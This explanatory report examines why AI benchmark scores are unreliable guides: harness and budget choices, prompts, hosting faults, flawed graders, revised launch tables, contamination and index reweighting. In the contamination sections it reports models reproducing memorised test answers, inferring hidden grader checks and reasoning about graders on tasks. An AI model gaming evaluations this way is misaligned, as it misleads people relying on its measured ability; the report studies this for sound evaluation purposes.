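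ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a similar approach for all benchmark scores in model releases, with outside auditors running both a standard setup and the company's own. People can still easily leave out the label when they quote a score. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra again reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 only with the adapter.

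The effect is usually smaller on other benchmarks, but still large enough to change a ranking. According to Epoch AI, switching harnesses changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. The way a harness sends its requests can also affect scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and the generic one that many testers use. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Epoch AI says in its FAQ that it uses the older interface for OpenAI's models, so its runs may slightly understate those models' scores.

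Footnotes to a launch table sometimes name the harness. If it is the developer's own product, such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, the score reflects both the model and the product. Often developers disclose little about the setup. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) reviewed the launches of early September 2026, when published scores put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 in agentic coding, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubted that ranking because the companies had published so little about their harnesses, prompts and tools. When those details are missing, a reader can wait for someone to run all three models in the same harness.

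### Token budgets and other limits

Most harnesses stop a model after a certain number of tokens, steps or minutes. A tight limit lowers the scores of models that solve problems slowly. CAISI allows 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified and a million on PortBench, and calculates them as follows:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

A run with 200,000 tokens of output, 500,000 of unique input and 5 million of total input would count as 200,000 + 115,000 + 100,000 = 415,000 weighted tokens, which is within the smaller budget. Total input can be that large because a model rereads much of its history at every step. Along with the harness, the budget is a likely reason for CAISI's low scores on SWE-Bench Verified.

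The memory and processing power available to a model can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes six runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that differed only in how strictly these resources were limited. The model scored six points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks it had failed before, for instance by installing large software packages that would not have fitted in memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

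Anthropic concludes that readers should be sceptical of leads below three points on such benchmarks unless the testers document their setups and the setups match. Launch tables rarely include memory limits, so this advice will apply to most close results. Evaluators are more likely to publish their limits; CAISI, for example, gives its budgets in an appendix.

### The prompt

The wording of the instructions usually matters little for a modern reasoning model on a simple test. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and several *temperatures* (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, and scores varied about as much when Epoch reran it without changing anything, so the differences may be due to chance.

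GLM-5.2 is an exception. Without Z.ai's prompt, it scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks. With the prompt, it was roughly level with the four other models in CAISI's results, but a loss of even 5% would have put it last on all three tests.

Z.ai's prompt contains no mathematical advice. It tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, in that order. The prompt may have raised scores by making the answers easier to grade, in which case the lower scores without it would be weak evidence about GLM-5.2's mathematical ability. Users who leave the prompt out may still get those worse results in practice.

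Differences like this are hard to trace afterwards. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the difference to settings but can't say which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature. The main independent sources publish more detail about their methods. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes prompt templates and the rules for extracting answers. Epoch publishes code for several of its tests and, for many runs, a log of every exchange with the model.

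### The hosting provider

Many companies host the same open-weight model, and some run it badly. Epoch AI tested several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, with everything else unchanged, and found that every model's score varied by host. Some hosts rejected requests because of traffic limits. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off early. At high effort, gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for some questions, and several hosts didn't allow that many.

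In this experiment, Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. Epoch normally fixes such errors before it publishes a score, so the experiment exaggerates their effect on its own results. A less careful tester might publish a score without fixing them.

Hosting faults affect new models most. GLM-4.6, which was recent at the time, had noticeably more trouble than the established Qwen3, and hosts usually fix such faults over time. Launch-week scores for open-weight models on third-party hosts are therefore likely to be too low, and may rise later even though the model hasn't changed. Evaluators with private tests are especially exposed to this problem because they may avoid the developer's own servers for fear of leaking the questions. Some of an open-weight model's weakness on private tests could thus come from poor hosting.

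Readers can check for this by looking for the host's name and for evidence that the tester first reproduced a known score. CAISI avoided hosts by running GLM-5.2 itself. The ECI has some protection because Epoch AI takes the best score for each benchmark, whichever host it came from. A bad host doesn't lower the ECI if another tester used a good one, but in launch week there may be only one result.

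### The grader

A correct answer gets no credit if the grader can't recognise it. Epoch AI found that the model Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would give 25%, because it often failed to put its answer in the required form. Some benchmarks use a second AI model as the grader, and tau-bench uses one to play the customer. According to Epoch, the choice of that second model can affect the score considerably.

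The answer key may also be wrong. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath at 43% in its three easier tiers and 40% in the hardest. It now rescales those old scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. If a model could legitimately get at most 60% in the hardest tier, a raw score of 45% becomes 75%. Comparing a raw score from the first version with one from the corrected second version would greatly exaggerate a newer model's improvement. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created, citing flawed tests as well as contamination (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

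Testers sometimes leave tasks out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. A score of 70% on 477 problems could correspond to between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23.

The number of attempts matters even more. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task, and its attempts are independent:

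| Scoring rule | Usual name | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | pass@1 | 60% |
| At least one success in three attempts | pass@3 | 1 − 0.4³ = 94% |
| Three successes in three attempts | pass^3 | 0.6³ = 22% |

A score listed without one of these names may follow any of the three rules. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* warns that companies sometimes report different numbers of attempts for the same benchmark.

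### Scores that changed after publication

These details can change even after a company has published its table. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, an article for the magazine Fortune, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement. OpenAI put the post online shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it and then restored it later that afternoon. The company said it couldn't disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but that the reason was unrelated to the scores. Five metrics changed. A dash in the last column means that Forlini reported no further change.

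| Metric | Model | First copy | Later copy | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | – |
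| Coding | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | – |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | – |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | – |

Astra's own FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 rose from 9.8 points to 19.6, then fell to 14.6. Other changes worked against Astra. Both Anthropic models gained on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, and Sol's higher ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller. TNW judged that the changes mostly favoured Astra. That fairly describes the copies from the first afternoon, but by the next evening OpenAI had reversed the largest change to Astra's own results and about half of the cut to Fable's.

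An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, harness and run, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models. Noise could easily explain the coding score, but it is a weaker explanation for a drop of almost ten points in a competitor's score, especially since OpenAI usually takes competitors' scores from published leaderboards. The company gave a specific reason only for ExploitBench, where the 11.5% came from an effort level that customers can't buy for Sol. OpenAI was looking into restoring the 5.5%.

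Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, suspected *benchmaxxing*, which here means rerunning tests under different conditions to get a higher score. They told Forlini that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. They also criticised Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, for giving "barely any details about the evaluation" of hallucinations and omitting even the number of questions.

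Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less surprised. Chen said the checkpoint, settings, harness and grader are usually still changing in the last days before a launch, so scores change with them. Chen would like companies to say what they changed in the test whenever they revise a score. The archived copies contain the new numbers but no reasons for them, so they fit both accounts. Until companies adopt a rule like Chen's, anyone who relies on a launch table should save a dated copy.

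A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published announcement gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for the adapter at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the higher-scoring setting. Outsiders can work this out because ARC Prize published a result for every setting, but they can't do the same for the hallucination rate, which comes from OpenAI's internal test.

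## Comparing public tests with held-out tests

A developer can run a benchmark correctly, disclose every setting and still publish a score that overstates how well its model will do on other work. The model may have seen the test items in training. The developer may have trained it heavily on tasks of the same type, or omitted the model's poor results from the launch table. A held-out test protects against memorisation and makes narrow training harder. Fixing the list of tests before seeing any results protects against selective reporting.

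*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses *benchleaking* to mean contamination with a benchmark's own test items, and *benchmaxxing* to mean training toward a benchmark without those items, for instance by writing similar examples or guessing what a grader rewards. The Stanford researchers whom Forlini quoted instead used "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test until the score improves. The table also covers selective reporting and gives the main alternative explanation in each case.

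| Explanation | Evidence that points to it | What else could produce that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model writes out test items, answers or hidden scoring rules that nobody gave it | Very little, if the text is long and exact |
| Training toward the test | Scores fall on new or altered tasks of the same kind | The new tasks are harder |
| Selective reporting | The model ranks lower on a list of tests that someone fixed in advance | The second list measures other skills |

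The distinction matters to a buyer because a memorised answer has no value outside the test, while training on a type of task can produce real skill at it. A programmer whose work resembles the benchmark may then see no drop in performance. With selective reporting, every published score can be accurate.

### Models that remember the test

Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI looked for contamination in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They compared models' scores on GSM8k, a public set of school word problems, with their scores on 1,205 new problems that people had written to match it. The new problems closely matched the originals. Annotators who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and two older models that could not have trained on GSM8k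 did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text also tended to lose more, which suggests memorisation. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so its GSM8k score exaggerated a real ability. In another 2024 study, Srivastava and colleagues changed the numbers in harder mathematics problems, and the results suggested contamination in leading models too.

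By 2026 there was direct evidence that leading closed models had memorised some public test material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model remembered.

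A model can score higher on this benchmark by using memorized information, because some tests check for things that the task description doesn't mention. For example, the tests for one task require a setting with a particular name. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name, and a guess that the hidden tests would check for it.

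OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that an older model often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. CAISI later measured 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a 489-task version. Even if all 11 missing tasks were among the flawed ones, that score would rise only to 85.5%, so both models must have passed some tasks that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. They may have guessed well or remembered the answers.

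OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks are broken. On those figures, at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete work passes, while others enforce requirements that a model would have to guess or remember.

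Contamination can also begin in the first stage of training, which produces a *base model* that developers later turn into an assistant. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models ordinary test questions and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out the next questions in the test set, in order and with the correct answers. In one case it copied a spelling mistake from the original. A test item counted as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched exactly. The study then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong:

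| Base model | Developer | HumanEval items leaked | Original average | Average without leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved a leaked item anyway. It cuts ERNIE's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 100% to 3.66%, which can't be its real ability. But the strict matching rule also misses items that a model has memorized imperfectly. The evidence that ERNIE's training data contained these tests is very strong, but how much they raised its score is uncertain.

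The same study found traces of hidden test rules in a finished model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It repeated an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models never see the tests that grade them. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. In ordinary attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor. An AI judge made these counts, so they may contain errors. But Schaeffer and Räuker found that the model kept following a hidden rule even after they edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a lucky guess.

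If the model had passed all nine tasks only because of memory, that would have added about 1.4 points to its Intelligence Index score. This would be enough to change the order of models with similar scores, but not to make a weak model look strong.

### Altered tasks and split benchmarks

Training toward a test is harder to prove, because the model has no memorized answers to reproduce. Researchers can alter familiar tasks slightly and see whether the score falls. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, does this with 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects involved, so training data should be less likely to contain the solutions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell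 from 83.8% to 68.0%.

Some of the drop may occur because the altered tasks are harder. Zhang and colleagues could rule this out for school arithmetic because they had human results and models too old to have seen the original test. A similar check here would need a model that had never trained on such tasks. A model's behaviour may also help show whether training on such tasks inflated its scores. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes a model that reasons about a "grader" on biology tasks even where none exists.

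Splitting a benchmark at random into public and private halves gives a fairer comparison, since both halves test the same skill. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most of the 20 models tested scored higher on the public half. The average gap was 8.4 percentage points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.8 points lower on the public half.

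Chance could explain much of the gap between public and held-out scores. A model that passes 70% of tasks would often show a gap of up to about six points between two random halves of this size. All 20 models took the same halves, so a slightly easier public half would raise nearly all the gaps. *MCP-Atlas* treats the differences between developers as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination. Those differences don't support the common suspicion that open-weight models are always the most overfitted to public tests.

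*GIM* (2026) describes a new benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, and reports almost no difference between results on its public and private halves. Across 47 combinations of model and settings, ability estimates from the two halves correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as inflated on the public half. A public test can therefore be sound while it is new, so a benchmark's age is worth checking at a launch, especially if its solutions have been online for years.

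*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set addresses only one. One kind, which the paper calls acquired contamination, happens during a test run, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released. The categories still need work, because two outsiders who applied them to published documents often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

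### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two lists of tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case of two sets of tests producing different results. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and about two months behind the leaders. CAISI evaluated it in May 2026 on nine benchmarks, including two held-out ones, and had committed to the overall list in advance. On those, V4 performed like the older GPT-5, about eight months behind the leaders.

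Log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), give a fairer comparison between tests than percentage points do, because a one-point difference means more near 100% than near 50%. Epoch AI uses log-odds in its formula for capability.

On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 scored 74%, which gives ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. Opus 4.6 scored 79%, which gives 1.32. The difference is 0.28, so the odds that Opus solves a task are about 1.3 times V4's. The table applies the same calculation to all nine benchmarks. A positive number means Opus did better.

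| Benchmark | Tasks | Access | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Opus lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Held out | 46% | 63% | +0.69 |
| PortBench | Translating programs | Held out | 44% | 60% | +0.65 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Public | 32% | 46% | +0.59 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | Public | 74% | 79% | +0.28 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Public | 90% | 91% | +0.12 |
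| FrontierScience | Science problems | Public | 74% | 72% | −0.10 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | −0.23 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% | −0.43 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | −1.03 |

Opus has its largest leads on the two held-out tests, where the odds of success are about twice V4's. This is what training toward public tests would produce, but the table fits other explanations almost as well. The lead on CTF-Archive-Diamond is nearly as large, and that test is public. V4 does well on mathematics and science questions and badly on puzzles, hacking and long programming tasks, so the important difference may be the skill and not the secrecy. (The last row looks dramatic only because log-odds stretch scores near 100%. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, and the two models are less than two problems apart.)

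The closest comparison is between the two software tests. Opus 4.6's lead over V4 is 0.37 larger in log-odds on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI published standard errors for V4 in July. If those for Opus 4.6 are similar to the ones it gave for Opus 4.8, the 95% margin around the 0.37 is roughly ±0.65, so the difference could be chance. The tasks also differ, since models translate programs in PortBench and repair them in SWE-Bench Verified.

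A comparison like this also doesn't show how much either score is inflated. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.5 had memorised SWE-bench material, so Opus 4.6 may have too. If contamination raised both models' scores by the same amount in log-odds, the log-odds difference between them would not change.

CAISI's overall result depends heavily on the top three rows. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, point out that each has a weakness. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the rest with an item response model. PortBench is private. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averaged the scores differently from the official leaderboard. The ARC-AGI-2 objection matters least here because CAISI scored every model in its table the same way, but the 46% is not comparable with official ARC-AGI-2 results.

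A more serious problem is that PortBench is private, so outsiders can't rerun it or look for faulty tasks. OpenAI could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because it could read the tasks, and a secret benchmark might have just as many flaws. Until CAISI publishes the detailed description it has promised, readers have to trust that PortBench's hidden test cases are fair.

Brand and Lambert also object to the simple harness and fixed token budgets. They argue that models should work in the coding tools they trained with, and they mention Bun, a real project whose developers moved it from one programming language to another with about a million lines of changes. PortBench probably understates what models can do at their best. But both models faced the same limits, so the limits explain V4's deficit only if they lowered V4's score more. Brand thinks the true gap between open-weight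 models and the leaders is smaller than Lambert does.

The evaluator may also have an interest in the result. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose head, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" when CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025. This is a good reason to check CAISI's choice of tests. But its V4 evaluation includes findings that favour DeepSeek, such as a lower cost than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score before drawing conclusions.

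Selective reporting is the best-supported explanation for the difference between two months and eight. It doesn't require DeepSeek to have cheated, and DeepSeek's model shows much of the same weakness on CAISI's public tests as on CAISI's private ones. Training toward public tests may have contributed, but nine benchmarks are too few to measure how much.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking

At launch, Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding "under similar token consumption". The scores CAISI published in July 2026 can be used to test this claim against Opus 4.8 on a public and a private benchmark. The Opus 4.6 figures come from the May evaluation.

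| | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| Opus 4.6 lead over GLM-5.2 in log-odds | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Opus 4.8 lead over GLM-5.2 in log-odds | 0.80 | 0.77 |

GLM-5.2 looks much worse against Opus 4.6 on the held-out test than on the public one, but it is equally far behind Opus 4.8 on both. Depending on which comparison they saw, a reader who saw only one could conclude that GLM-5.2 was badly overfitted to public tests or not overfitted at all.

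The conclusions differ because Opus 4.8 is eight points ahead of Opus 4.6 on the public test but less than one point ahead on PortBench. Anthropic may have improved skills that PortBench doesn't measure, or Opus 4.8 may have memorized more of SWE-bench. PortBench's standard errors of about four points could also hide a real improvement. Z.ai's claim fails on both tests under CAISI's conditions, so contamination isn't needed to explain the failure. The claim might still hold with Z.ai's choice of benchmarks, harness and budget.

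GLM-5.2's overall ability appeared almost three months closer to that of the leading models at launch than in CAISI's later assessment. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index as it stood on 17 June, the day after the release. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, the same as GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. CAISI later found it most similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older than GLM-5.2.

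The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result on hacking skills. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, which put it four to seven months behind. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Although the two institutes work together, their agreement makes it less likely that American bias produced CAISI's result.

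CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in November 2025, shows why the skill being tested matters so much. CAISI published these scores in December:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 66.7 | 91.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
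| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |

Kimi beat Opus 4 on questions with short answers and lost to it on work that takes many steps. The tests in the table are all public, so a difference between public and held-out tests can't explain the pattern. If CAISI had compared a public science test with a private programming test, Kimi would have seemed to do badly on private tests when it was just weaker at programming. The harness may also have contributed, since its effect on Kimi's SWE-bench Verified result (up to 15%) is larger than the difference between Kimi and Opus 4 here.

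### How many months open-weight models are behind

Many benchmarks together give a steadier measure than a single one. A 2026 comparison used 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. The lag was 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones.

The method sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first reaches each one to when an open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and passed several thresholds that DeepSeek-R1 passed on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The researchers collected about 110 such measurements and drew a smoothed trend through them, placing each at the release date of the open-weight model. This avoids a bias from thresholds that no open-weight model has reached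 yet, since their final lags are unknown.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used an earlier version of this method with only one benchmark, WeirdML, whose tasks are private. It found that open-weight models had not matched o1's performance on those tasks 11 months after o1-preview's release. The larger comparison found the same broad trend on its public and private benchmarks. The lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

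The difference between private and public tests fits the idea that developers of open-weight models train more toward public benchmarks. It has several other possible causes:

- The two groups test different things. The public group contains many older question-and-answer and mathematics tests, while the private group includes abstract puzzles, research mathematics and METR's long tasks.
- Several public benchmarks rely partly on scores that developers reported themselves, which may make open-weight models look closer to the leaders.
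- Faulty outside hosts may lower open-weight models' scores, especially on private tests.
- Some private tests aren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath questions, for example, which could raise closed models' scores and lengthen the apparent lag.

Missing results also distort the measured lag between closed and open-weight models, which comes out too long if nobody tested the open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold first. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which measurements to reject for this reason and overruled it in some cases, always to accept more data. The winner's curse also makes the measured lag start too early if testers run more closed models than open ones.

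Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag. On its capabilities index, the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months, or eight index points, between January and late May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent leading model that was not significantly better, meaning that the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of Epoch's bootstrap refits. This is a generous definition of catching up, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

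Six months is at the top of the range for public tests in the 17-benchmark comparison, so different definitions of catching up explain part of the disagreement. The threshold method also tends to give longer lags. When a new open-weight model is much better than earlier ones, it crosses several thresholds at once, including low ones that closed models passed long before, while Epoch's method counts only the most recent leading model that the new model matches.

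The choice of tests probably explains some of the rest. Epoch's index combines public and private benchmarks, and Epoch warns that its four-month estimate may be too low. It cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train more aggressively toward public ones. It also notes that the leading companies don't always release their best models, which affects any estimate based on released models.

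A claim that a new open-weight model is four months behind therefore depends on which tests and which definition produced the number. It also depends on the skill tested. In the later results listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was 6–7 months for cyber tasks in October 2026 and about seven months for a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

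## When the index itself changes after a launch

The publisher of an index can replace its tests at any time, which can change a model's rank even though the model itself has not changed. For example, in GPT-6 Astra's first week, its lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew from zero to six points across successive versions of the Intelligence Index.

On 3 September 2026, its launch day, Astra scored 61 points on version 4.1.1 of the index. Artificial Analysis reported, in text that Willison quoted that day, that this matched Sol's score and was five points below Claude Fable 5.1's. A launch-day copy of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the model eighth of 202 in its class. OpenAI charged two and a half times Sol's price per token for Astra, so it looked like a poor purchase.

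Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 the next day. Astra now came second, four points ahead of Sol. By 9 September the company had moved to version 4.3, on which Artificial Analysis had Astra six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1 in first place. These are the scores of four leading models on the first and last of those versions:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
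| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

Every score fell because the new tests were harder, but Astra's fell least. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol then held at six points. On 29 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol five points above GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below Astra.

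### What changed between the versions

The methodology page of Artificial Analysis includes a version history. It lists nine versions between January and November 2026, four of them from September:

| Version | Start | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt; removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June | Moved three tests to newer versions; removed IFBench; gave agentic tasks more weight |
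| 4.1.1 | August | Replaced the AI graders of three tests; updated τ³-Banking |
| 4.2 | September | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; removed GPQA Diamond; corrected two graders; changed most weights |
| 4.3 | September | Replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 4.0 |
| 4.3.1 | September | Updated the AI judges that compare two models' work |
| 4.3.2 | September | Changed how those comparisons become Elo ratings |
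| 5.0 | October | Added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR; replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond |
| 5.0.1 | November | Regraded CritPt v2 |

At launch, Astra did worse than Sol on four tests, according to TNW: GDPval-AA (professional tasks from 44 occupations), τ³-Banking (customer support at a bank), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents). These tests made up 48% of version 4.1.1 of the index, 30% of version 4.2 and 25% of version 4.3, and none of them remained in version 5.0.

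The index gained four tests in September, and Astra led three of them: GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 led the fourth, AA-Briefcase, which had the largest weight, though Astra still beat Sol on it.

The next table shows how the weights changed and gives an estimate of how much each test contributed to Astra's six-point lead on version 4.3. Each contribution is the difference between the two models' scores multiplied by the test's weight. For the two Elo-rated tests, 100 Elo points count as five percentage points. A dash means the test was absent from that version or the published results are too vague to calculate its contribution.

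| Test | Astra compared with Sol | Weight, 4.1.1 | Weight, 4.2 | Weight, 4.3 | Index points, 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | about 45 Elo lower | 20% | 10% | 10% | −0.2 |
| τ³-Banking | lower | 14% | 5% | – | – |
| SciCode | lower at launch | 8% | 10% | 10% | – |
| AA-LCR | lower at launch | 6% | 5% | 5% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 6% | – | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 12% | 10% | 10% | – |
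| CritPt | – | 6% | 10% | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench (4.0 from version 4.3) | 19 points higher on 4.0 | 16% | 10% | 10% | +1.9 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 points higher | 8% | 10% | 10% | +0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding made-up answers | 41 points higher | 4% | 5% | 5% | +2.1 |
| AA-Briefcase | about 90 Elo higher | – | 15% | 15% | +0.7 |
| GDP.pdf | 4 points higher | – | 10% | 10% | +0.4 |
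| AutomationBench-AA | about 9 points higher | – | – | 5% | +0.4 |

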